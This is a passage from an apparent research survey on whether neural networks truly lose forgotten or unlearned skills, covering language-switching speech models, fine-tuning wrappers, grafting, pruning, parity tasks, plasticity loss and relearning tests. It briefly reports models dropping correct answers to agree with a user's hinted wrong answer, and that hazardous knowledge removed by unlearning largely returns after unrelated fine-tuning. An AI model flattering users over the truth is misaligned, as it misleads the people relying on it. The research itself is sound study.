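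The researchers trained speech recognition models with 109.3 million parameters, using about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of English, French and German. In their main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. At the switch, the German models got about 14% of words wrong, compared with 6% for fully trained ones, so they were competent but could still improve. The researchers also left out the usual late reduction in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. With that reduction, the German might have survived only because later updates were too small to change it.

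These models have an encoder, which turns sound into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those into text by predicting one token at a time. To measure how much German was left, Plantinga and colleagues connected the changing encoder to the decoder from the original German model. Within 4,000 updates, the share of tokens the decoder predicted correctly had fallen to 25.9%. It scored 25.4% when given shuffled input instead of the real representations, because it could guess some tokens from the preceding text. The decoder was therefore no longer getting anything useful from the audio.

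The switched models reached 93.6% accuracy in French, almost the same as the 93.7% for models that had trained on French for the same total number of updates. Their German training also gave them a head start, as they reached 80% in French with 30% fewer updates than models that began from random weights. The switched models kept the general capacity they had built up by learning German, even as they lost their German.

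But the encoder may still have had some information about German after the fall to 25.9%. The old decoder could use that information only in the form the original encoder had supplied, and French training might have changed that form. This is similar to the problem with the alexia patient whose word form area survived but lost its input. A relearning test can detect information that the old decoder could no longer use.

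When Plantinga and colleagues trained the models on German, those that had learned it before French reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). The German-first models also needed 12.8% fewer steps (10.9% to 14.8%) than a second control group that had learned English before French, so most of the advantage came from having learned German rather than from having learned and lost another language.

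Together, the two figures imply that the English-first models needed about 2% fewer steps than the French-only ones. Forgetting English had therefore not made them worse at learning German, which was not in their earlier training. The Japanese training was the same kind of check for the adoptees, and it also showed no loss of general learning capacity.

### Finding the trace by swapping layers

The encoder has 12 layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. To find where it represents speech sounds, Plantinga and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which sound was present at each moment. The probes did best on layers 5 to 8, so the researchers call layers 1 to 4 "pre-phonemic", meaning that the model has not yet fully sorted the audio into phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. The switched models' advantage over models that had never been trained on the lost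 language was largest in those first four layers and disappeared in the last four.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it when relearning. To test that, the researchers swapped blocks of layers between a German-first model and a French-only model. If the German advantage depends on layers 1 to 4, the German-first model should lose it when given the French-only model's first four layers, and the French-only model should gain some of it when given the German-first model's. Swapping a block that the advantage doesn't depend on should leave it unchanged.

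Layers from two separately trained networks don't fit together directly, because each network organizes its representations differently. After each swap, the researchers trained only the connecting parts at the edges of the transplanted block, for 2,000 steps in the language both models knew. They then taught both models German and compared them. Each had gone through the same operation, so any general damage from it should affect both.

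Swapping the first four layers consistently left the smallest difference in relearning speed. The abstract says the advantage disappears, while the introduction says the swap removes a significant fraction of it. The introduction's more cautious description seems better, and even a partial reduction is enough to show that the early layers contribute to faster relearning rather than just retaining traces that have no effect on it.

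Longer training on the first language did not steadily enlarge the trace. Plantinga and colleagues compared models by measuring which of the same 500 recordings each model treated as similar. By this measure, the trace in the early layers roughly doubled between 3,400 and 5,000 updates of first-language training, then levelled off and began to shrink slightly, except in models that switched from English to French, where it kept growing. The measure also did not clearly separate German from the closely related English, so the relearning result is better evidence that something specific to German survived.

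The human evidence only partly fits this location. *Effects of early language exposure on speech category learning and speaker identification* (Deschamps, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that Chinese adoptees learned to categorise tones better than French speakers and had more activity in the left primary auditory cortex, which processes sound at an early stage. Choi and colleagues, however, argue that their adoptees kept abstract knowledge. The adoptees' learning carried over to consonants they had not practised, and their pronunciation also improved more than that of the controls, without training.

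These views may conflict less than they seem to. The three Korean "t" sounds differ in voice timing and pitch, as do the three "k" sounds and the three "p" sounds. Someone who still notices those cues could use them to distinguish all nine sounds without having kept an abstract category. In the pronunciation test, people repeated what they heard, so better hearing could have helped there too. But it is hard to rule out that some abstract knowledge also survived.

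### Single facts in a language model

A language consists of thousands of connected skills, so the trace left by a forgotten language could be a general familiarity with how it sounds. Zhou's experiment with invented facts, described earlier, is a narrower test because the saving depended on having learned a particular name and answer together.

Zhou gave each of 576 facts all three histories, each in a different copy of the model. A copy either learned the correct pairing, read its two parts separately, or learned a wrong answer. Because every fact had every history, easy facts could not favour one history over another.

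All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. Zhou stopped after 100 steps, close to the point where forgetting was deepest, and taught each original fact again using two sentences. The copies relearned the correctly taught facts about 0.69 of an update sooner than those whose parts had only appeared separately. A completely new fact took just under four updates, so the saving was about 18% of that.

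The main weakness is still that the model only partly forgot. At the chosen point, the odds it gave to the correct answer were about one and a half times as high for taught facts as for the separated ones. Zhou adjusted for this head start and still found a saving, but a statistical adjustment is less convincing than testing a model that has forgotten the facts. The experiment also used only one model and three training runs.

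Some of the lost knowledge came back without any reminder. By step 250 of the same stream, the odds for the taught facts had risen again to between three and four and a half times those for the separated ones, so the low point was partly a temporary effect of starting on new material. The relearning advantage was almost the same at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 250, so how badly the model answered was a poor guide to how much easier it would be to teach.

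### Why a little survives

Savings of 14% and 18% are small, close to what Ebbinghaus saved when relearning his lists after a month. In the terms used earlier, the speech models' C1/C2 is about 1.17, so a model never trained on German needed only 17% more training than one that had forgotten it. This still meets the strict definition of suppression because an advantage remains, but most of the practical benefit of having learned German was gone. Deliberate unlearning can leave far larger savings, as in some of the chess models discussed later.

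Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the trace survives in the early layers because all the later layers depend on them. Changing how a network detects basic features of sound would disturb every later step, whereas changing which word a group of sounds stands for affects much less. In support, they cite earlier work in which image networks first trained on blurred images remained worse at classifying pictures afterwards, while networks first trained on upside-down images did not. Blurring removes the fine detail from which early features form, but flipping preserves it.

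Two languages also have the most in common in the early layers. French training has to replace German words, which are wrong answers in French, but it can keep many of the features that detect sounds. Those features can't all be necessary for French, since the French-only models did equally well without the German trace. More likely, many different sets of early features work well for French, and a model that starts with German ends up with a set that also suits German slightly better. Further French training then puts little pressure on the model to change that set. If so, the trace would be hard to delete separately, because the model also uses the weights that hold it for French.

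It is less clear how much of this applies to people. Plantinga and colleagues fixed the size of their networks and the learning rate in advance, whereas a child's brain grows and changes as the child learns. Their result shows that a learner can keep traces of an early language without a biologically timed critical period, but people may still have one. The models also learned from transcripts and could transcribe most German words correctly before the switch, while the youngest adoptees had heard only a few months of speech and could not yet talk.

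The sizes of the savings can't be compared directly either, because Plantinga and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy in transcribing a whole language, while Choi and colleagues measured accuracy on a few consonants after a fixed amount of training. The models' languages were also fairly closely related, unlike Korean and Dutch. The models only transcribed speech, so their results don't directly test whether grammar leaves a weaker trace than sound, as Plantinga and colleagues' account predicts.

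## Skills added by fine-tuning, and attempts to take them out

The speech models lost most of their German during long training at a learning rate that never came down. Developers usually fine-tune a language model more gently, on fewer examples and with a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower than in the original training. Such a small change might give the model a new skill, or it might only alter when the model uses skills it already has. In the second case, a skill that fine-tuning seemed to delete may still be there. A skill it seemed to add may have been there already, in which case undoing the fine-tuning would not remove it.

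### Counting with a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used artificial tasks so they would know what each network could do before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a network learned to count how often the letter a, b or c appeared in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the questions were about a, so the network had almost no practice with b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b's, often on strings that had exactly one more b than a. A network that could already count a's could answer correctly on those strings by counting the a's and adding one.

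The networks with little practice took this shortcut and failed on strings where it didn't work. They also became much worse at counting a's. But after Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons (the units that make up a layer), the networks could count a's again and did worse on the new task. A linear probe could also read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. If the old ability computes f(x), the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation such as adding one.

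They also retrained the networks on the original task, counting a's. Networks that had substantial practice counting b's before fine-tuning could count a's well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A control network that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. C1/C2 was therefore about 1.5 even for the networks with little practice, and the old skill was suppressed rather than removed.

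The wrapper result did not hold in every case. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth and a hundredth of the original learning rate. At the higher rate, probes recovered the count of a's less well in the networks that had relied on the shortcut. The researchers also built some transformers directly from a short program, so they could see where the counting happened. In these, the higher rate changed which letters the network attended to, but only when the data offered no shortcut. Fine-tuning therefore seems to produce a wrapper when the learning rate is low and an existing ability is almost enough for the new task.

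Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on small language models that write children's stories. The models first learned to include features such as a plot twist on request. They were then fine-tuned in several ways to stop writing twists, and finally retrained to write them again. The control model had never been trained on stories with twists. The table gives the share of stories in which a GPT-3.5 classifier found a twist.

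| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories filtered out, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering plus randomisation, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering plus randomisation, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never taught twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone had not hidden the skill. The two models with randomisation make the fairest comparison, because they started level with the control and still relearned faster. The figures are noisy (another model went from 88% to 50% and back to 75%). The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so the advantage was in speed, as it was for the Korean adoptees.

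### When the old ability isn't enough

Later studies of larger models partly confirm this picture. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examined a task in which a model must work out from a sentence who receives something. It reports that fine-tuning strengthened the components that already did this and caused others to copy them. No new mechanism appeared, even with longer training.

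Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that GPT-2 gets about 98% on that task without any fine-tuning. They chose tasks that their models did badly at first, including arithmetic, number sequences and least common multiples. They traced the circuit for each task, meaning the components that matter most for it and the connections between them. Fine-tuning changed the connections two to three times as much as the components, mostly in the middle layers. So when a model starts out weak, fine-tuning appears to rewire existing parts, not just add a wrapper. However, the tracing method keeps only the highest-scoring 5% of connections, so some of the apparent rewiring could come from connections moving across that cut-off.

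Fine-tuning can also expose a behaviour that the original model already had. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that give up a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B." They fine-tuned a base model (one with no assistant training) on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Most base models already followed hints when the question came as plain text, so the short fine-tuning had extended an existing behaviour to chat.

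Gupta and colleagues also tried to remove the behaviour. In three models, resetting the output of eight attention heads (components that move information between words) reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. But hint-following barely changed when they gave the fine-tuned models the base model's weights for such heads. The heads carried out the behaviour in both the base and fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning had changed something elsewhere. Finding the circuit for a skill is therefore not enough to find the change that brought the skill out.

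### Grafting a skill onto the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the change itself. Their method, called grafting, starts with the weights before fine-tuning, θ_pre, and after it, θ_ft. A mask γ assigns each weight a 1 or a 0, and the grafted model is

θ_graft = γ · θ_ft + (1 − γ) · θ_pre,

with the multiplication done weight by weight. Wherever the mask is 1, the grafted model takes the fine-tuned value, and everywhere else it keeps the original one. If a mask with very few 1s gives a model that does the task well, those few weights are enough to carry the skill.

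Panigrahi and colleagues found such a mask by starting with the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. They let the mask take values between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent could adjust it, then ran 100 steps to lower the error on the task while keeping the weights fixed. The search was necessary because a mask of the same size that only picked the weights that had changed most did much worse.

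"Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models" studies RoBERTa-base, an older language model, fine-tuned on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Copying the fine-tuned values of fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, into the original model recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on average. On one set of film reviews, this grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned one 92.3%. On a harder task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the scores were 84.7% and 88.0%. The grafted model therefore kept 96% of the accuracy on that task but, because guessing gives 50%, only about 91% of the improvement over chance.

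When one model learned several tasks together, the masks for different tasks barely overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped more. Grafting the weights for some tasks gave good results on those tasks and related ones but not on the rest. In these studies, this is the closest ordinary fine-tuning comes to producing separate modules.

Two other findings suggest that the same skill can be stored in different parts of a model. First, the result depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdamW, a common optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, no small mask worked well unless training also penalised the total distance the weights moved. Second, a model can learn the same tasks when training adjusts only its biases (constants added inside each layer), although grafting only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model doesn't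 work. Grafting shows that a few thousand weights are sufficient for the skill, but resetting them might not remove it if the other changes from fine-tuning also support it.

### How little fine-tuning has to change

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have trained far fewer parameters, mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and training rewards the good ones. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school-level maths problems by adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, reached only 83% with the same number of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes the model absorb every detail of the examples, relevant or not, whereas a reward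 carries only a little information about what worked.

Twenty-six bytes cannot hold a method for solving maths problems, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already. Some of the gain may not come from better maths. In a second set-up in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on the same kind of problem before fine-tuning, which suggests that the first figure partly reflects how the model was prompted or scored. In that set-up, the 13 numbers still raised its scores on harder tests, for instance from 30.0% to 54.5% on a set of competition problems.

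Training a small number of values can change many weights. The method of Morris and colleagues is an extreme form of LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two much thinner matrices, so that W′ = W + AB. The two thin matrices form an adapter, and the width they share is its rank. Even with a rank of 1, every entry of W′ can differ from W. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, recovered 73% to 90% of a fully fine-tuned model's reasoning performance with a rank-1 adapter. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a rank-1 adapter with 0.09% as many parameters as the model learned two spatial reasoning tasks almost perfectly through supervised training on step-by-step examples.

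Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, instead counted the weights that fine-tuning changed. Reinforcement learning changed roughly 5% to 30% of them, and supervised fine-tuning 85% to 94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning on only those weights and froze the rest, they got almost the same model.

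Later work weakens this as evidence for a compact, separable skill. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes most of the unchanged weights to this rounding combined with low learning rates, and cites a finding that these weights do change when training uses full precision. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) partly disagrees, arguing that reinforcement learning really does tend to avoid the weights that matter most to the network's existing structure, and that rounding only makes this visible. Both accounts allow for many small changes that the stored weights don't show. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the share of changed weights grows as training continues, so the set of changed weights isn't fixed.

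Some fine-tuning also adds a lot of material. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared a maths model with a version fine-tuned to reason using a larger model's transcripts. Only a small fraction of the new features it found were related to reasoning, and much of the rest may be knowledge of the subject. To remove the reasoning, a developer would have to separate it from that knowledge.

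### Training on random answers

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried to remove skills by fine-tuning. They took 21 tasks, reduced each to a choice between two answers, and trained Llama 2 7B to do each one well. Then they trained it again on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. If this removed the skill, accuracy on new questions should have fallen to 50%.

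Accuracy fell to 50% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and on a test of whether a sentence is grammatical. But the model still answered 86% of new questions correctly on a set of easy science questions, and 69% on everyday physical reasoning. The researchers stopped training once accuracy dropped below 50%, so the scores of exactly 50% partly reflect that rule. There were also exceptions to the pattern, as accuracy stayed at 79% on a second test of whether one sentence follows from another.

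Forgetting tended to spread further on tasks where the model had been less confident in the right answer, and on tasks whose questions produced similar internal activations, though both were weak predictors. A task's difficulty did not predict whether the model would forget it. The task used to train the model on random answers mattered less than the task used to test it. Training on random answers to science questions, for example, left the model good at science but damaged its judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. One explanation is that this training weakens the model's preference for correct answers in general, and tasks where that preference was already weak are affected first.

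Even where forgetting spread, linear probes could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was shallow. But the probes had worked about equally well on the model before any fine-tuning, so what survived may be general representations from the original training, whether or not the fine-tuned skill survived too. Zhang and colleagues retrained the models, but only to compare the order in which the models learned and forgot examples. They did not measure whether the models relearned the forgotten tasks faster than a control that had never been taught them.

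### Pruning away the ability to code

Deleting neurons is a more direct approach. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding, which their models had learned in the original training rather than through fine-tuning. They gave each neuron the score

importance for code / (importance for general text + ε),

where importance is the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated.

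In the largest OPT model the researchers tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, code accuracy fell by about 35%. Coding and general text were harder to separate in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. The researchers had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, but now suspect it makes neurons more specialised. This remains a guess because the model families differ in other ways too.

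Pochinkov and Schoots thought pruning was more likely than other methods to erase a skill, but considered a relearning test too expensive to run. Deleting a few neurons in the counting networks brought a skill back, which is a reason for caution.

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tested the pruning method on newer models. It could remove maths and keep coding, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of their neurons, probably because the two skills share neurons. Their best alternative checks whether a prompt produces activations typical of the unwanted skill and, if so, replaces the answer with a refusal. For most skills, this reduced performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. Like the activation redirection described earlier, it hides the skill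 without changing the weights.

### Teaching in a way that makes unlearning easier

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the unlearning methods the same and varied how the models had learned. They fine-tuned three models on facts about invented people, then applied either gradient ascent or weight subtraction, which involves training a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and moving the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Their score measures how far the forget set fades before the retain set does, where 0.5 means both fade at the same rate.

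Facts the model had learned from three differently worded texts were harder to unlearn than facts it learned from one. But unlearning worked better overall when all the facts, including those to be kept, came in three wordings than when they all came in one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way.

Mixing facts together in the training text had a larger effect. When each passage combined several facts about a person and only some were to be unlearned, the score was close to 0.5 in almost every test, compared with around 0.6 or more when each text held one fact. Unlearning whole passages worked better, as did giving each fact its own sentence within a passage. Unlearning only some of the mixed facts probably works less well because the model attaches them all to the person's name, so weakening one weakens the others. The study covers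 facts rather than skills, and its score doesn't include relearning, so facts that seem easier to unlearn may only be suppressed.

### Which skills come off cleanly

A developer who has kept the original weights can remove a fine-tuned skill completely. An adapter makes this easy because the rest of the model never changes. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a model that switches between ordinary chat and longer reasoning by turning an adapter off and on. Removing the adapter leaves exactly the model that existed before fine-tuning, so C2 equals C1 and the skill counts as removed.

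Removing C1 may achieve little in practice, because C1 can be tiny. A model that needs only 13 numbers to become much better at maths is still very close to that skill after someone deletes them. The model's performance before fine-tuning is therefore the best guide to whether removal will matter. If it could already do most of the task, removing the adapter hides an ability that a short training run can restore. If fine-tuning supplied knowledge the model lacked, removing the adapter takes that knowledge away, and getting it back requires the training material.

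Removing a skill is harder when it is mixed into the ordinary weights and the developer wants to keep other things learned in the same training. The difficulty then depends mainly on how much the skill shares with what should stay. Different training texts, and perhaps a penalty on how far the weights move, make the two easier to separate, while shared passages and neurons make this harder. Further fine-tuning at a low learning rate is the least promising way to remove an ability from the original training. Of the experiments covered here, only those of Jain and colleagues compared relearning with a never-taught control, and the old ability came back faster than the control could learn it.

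## A toy network in which learning one skill depends on others

In the cases so far, losing a skill did little visible harm to the ability to learn. The speech models that had forgotten English learned German no more slowly than models that had only ever learned French. But some skills matter mainly because they make other skills learnable, and losing one of those could do more harm. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task in which this dependence is strong and easy to measure.

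### Parity of selected bits

Each input is a string of 0s and 1s that begins with control bits, which choose the subtask, and continues with task bits. Each control bit stands for a fixed group of task bits, and the groups don't overlap. The right answer is the parity of all the task bits in the groups whose control bits are 1. Parity is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, and 0 if it is even.

Suppose there are two control bits and six task bits. The first control bit stands for task bits 1, 4 and 6, and the second for task bits 2, 3 and 5. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1, the answers are:

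| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | all six | 4 | 0 |

The first two rows are simple tasks and the third is a combined task. The network has to learn from examples which task bits belong to which control bit. The answer to the combined task is the parity of the two simple answers. Here both are 1, and their sum is even, so the combined answer is 0. A network that can already do the simple tasks can use their answers as a shortcut instead of starting again from the six bits.

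Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge is almost useless. Someone who knows five of the six relevant bits in a random string can still only guess, since the sixth is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The gradient therefore provides little guidance until the network is using nearly all the relevant bits. Larger groups of bits are much harder to find, because there are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

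### Learning the parts and the whole

In the main experiment, each of four control bits stood for 4 of the 64 task bits, so the combined task depended on 16 task bits. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons from 40 random seeds. When the training data mixed the four simple tasks and the combined task in equal parts, 27 of the 40 networks learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, usually within the first 200 million. When the data contained only the combined task, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion. Only a fifth of the mixed examples were of the combined task, so training on the simple tasks helped far more than additional training on the combined task.

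The likely explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to find the parity of 16 bits directly. Networks with one hidden layer, which have no second hidden layer to combine the parities, learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer until the network had about as many weights as the two-layer version did not help (16 of 40 succeeded).

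The simple tasks must also help in some other way, because even the one-layer networks learned faster with the mixed data than networks trained on the combined task alone. But training on the simple tasks doesn't guarantee success, since 13 of the two-layer networks failed despite this training.

### When a skill is part of the capacity to learn

The simple parities are narrow skills, but they are also part of a network's general capacity because they are representations that make the combined task learnable. Removing them before the network learns the combined task could therefore take away most of its chance of learning it.

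This is an inference from the order of learning, because Michaud and colleagues did not delete a simple task from a network that had learned it and then measure new learning. The result would probably depend on the method of deletion. Suppression might change only the network's answers and leave the parities in its first layer, where later training could still build on them. True removal would leave the network like one that had never learned the simple tasks, and all 40 networks trained without them failed. If so, methods that remove a prerequisite more thoroughly are more likely to impair later learning.

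It is unclear how often real skills depend on each other this strongly. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad range of text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills appear in a similar order across language models, starting with copying and ending with multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. This could be because the earlier skills are prerequisites for the later ones, or because simple skills are quicker to learn. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), however, small transformers often learned the parts of an arithmetic task in parallel or in the reverse of the expected order, for example getting the higher-place digits right before the lower ones.

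Better evidence comes from experiments that change what a model can do before training it further. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a study of habits such as checking one's work and backtracking. Models without these habits gained less from the same reinforcement learning, and training on text rich in these habits beforehand substantially increased the gains. A model that lost the habit of checking its work might therefore become worse at learning many other things.

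In Qu's experiments on three small language models, some models could reliably perform every step of a task separately but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps, they began to improve with reinforcement learning.

### Cutting a network down to one skill

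Prerequisites are one way that removing a skill could cause wider damage. Another is that skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple parities and their combination. They then tried to keep the combined task of the first family and remove that of the second by deleting neurons. They gave each neuron the score

|average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|,

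measured on the wanted task, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first.

Accuracy on the wanted task soon fell, but another 1,000 training steps on that task could often restore it. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. However, the researchers could often recover some accuracy on the unwanted task too, even after deleting as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted one. Some neurons were important for both task families, although the two used entirely different task bits.

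The overlap varied between random seeds. In some networks, the same procedure removed the unwanted task so well that brief retraining did not bring it back. How easily two skills can be separated therefore depends partly on chance events in training, and success on one network is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

Michaud and colleagues got better results by training the network on the wanted task for another 10,000 steps before pruning, with the added penalty

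R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²),

where each group g contains the weights into and out of one neuron. Because the penalty applies to each neuron's weights as a group, it encourages training to shut down whole neurons that the wanted task can do without. The researchers could then delete more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

This is good evidence that the skill was no longer easy to recover. It does not prove that the skill was removed, because Michaud and colleagues did not compare relearning with learning in a network that had never been taught the skill. Their method also protects only one task, whereas unlearning usually aims to remove one skill and keep all the others. They did not test whether the narrowed networks could still learn new tasks.

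Skills also overlap in language models. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a 1-billion-parameter model for Python code, choosing which neurons to remove by their estimated importance worked better at first than choosing at random, but the difference disappeared after moderate retraining. They had not isolated a separate set of Python neurons, whereas researchers using grafting found small sets of weights for some fine-tuned skills. Li and colleagues found that some languages are easier to separate than others. Adjusting neurons to make a model forget English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but making it forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly reduced performance in at least one other language.

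### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning in general without losing any particular prerequisite. Researchers call this "loss of plasticity" and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested it with photographs in 1,000 categories. They paired the categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less well.

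The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on five categories, then added five more at a time. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same categories, but by the time it had all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its neurons had become almost permanently inactive. Such neurons contribute little to the output and are hard to revive through gradient descent.

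Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a few of the least-used neurons new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network can already do. In the last hidden layer of the second network, it replaced about one neuron every 200 updates, which was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising a learning rate that has fallen too far can restore many of the conditions for learning new features, so the damage may be partly reversible.

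So far, the effect has been much smaller in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they taught a copy of the model a ninth language, Vietnamese, and then discarded the copy. They measured how fast the copy learned by the area under its prediction-error curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster.

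Practice on other languages initially made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5% for the largest. The trend eventually reversed in every model, after the first cycle in the smallest and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate that the decline would start after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a 1-billion-parameter model. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on a steady mixture of the eight languages, so abrupt switching between languages is not the only cause.

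A single unlearning run is far shorter than this, and Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. Repeated unlearning could be riskier. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one set of examples after another. Unlearning worked less well on later sets, and some information from earlier sets came back without any retraining on it.

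Their explanation is that successive requests push the weights in some of the same directions. In a simplified linear model with gradient ascent, each request multiplies the weights' component in a shared direction by at least 1 + ρ, where ρ is positive, so t requests multiply it by at least (1 + ρ)ᵗ. The weights would grow without limit unless later updates became weaker or cancelled earlier ones, which would produce the two failures. However, this study measures how well a network can keep forgetting, not how well it can learn something new.

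### Does unlearning slow the learning of other skills?

No published study seems to have unlearned one skill from a language model and then set out to measure how fast the model learns an unrelated one. The usual tests of retained knowledge can't show whether learning has slowed. A network that also knew several unrelated tasks could keep perfect scores on them after someone removed the simple parities, yet lose the ability to learn the combined parity in any reasonable time.

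Current scores can even be misleading about how well a model will learn. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the strength of weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, during original training. Some models that scored worse after that training did better after fine-tuning than models that had scored higher.

The closest direct test is a by-product of research on making unlearning last, reported in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to unlearn hazardous knowledge, then fine-tuned it separately on six unrelated tasks, including school maths and judging film reviews. The biology column in the table averages three points during that fine-tuning.

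| Model | Biology questions before fine-tuning | Biology questions during fine-tuning | School maths after fine-tuning | Average of the six tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 63% | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 32% | 58% | 42.4% | 82.4% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 48% | 53% | 40.0% | 80.3% |

The RMU model learned the new tasks about as well as the original. The NPO model finished 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points lower on all six, which may indicate mild damage. But the researchers kept training until accuracy stopped improving much, so these scores measure final accuracy rather than learning speed. The RMU model also recovered most of its biology score during the fine-tuning, so its results don't show that a model can learn normally while the unwanted knowledge stays lost.

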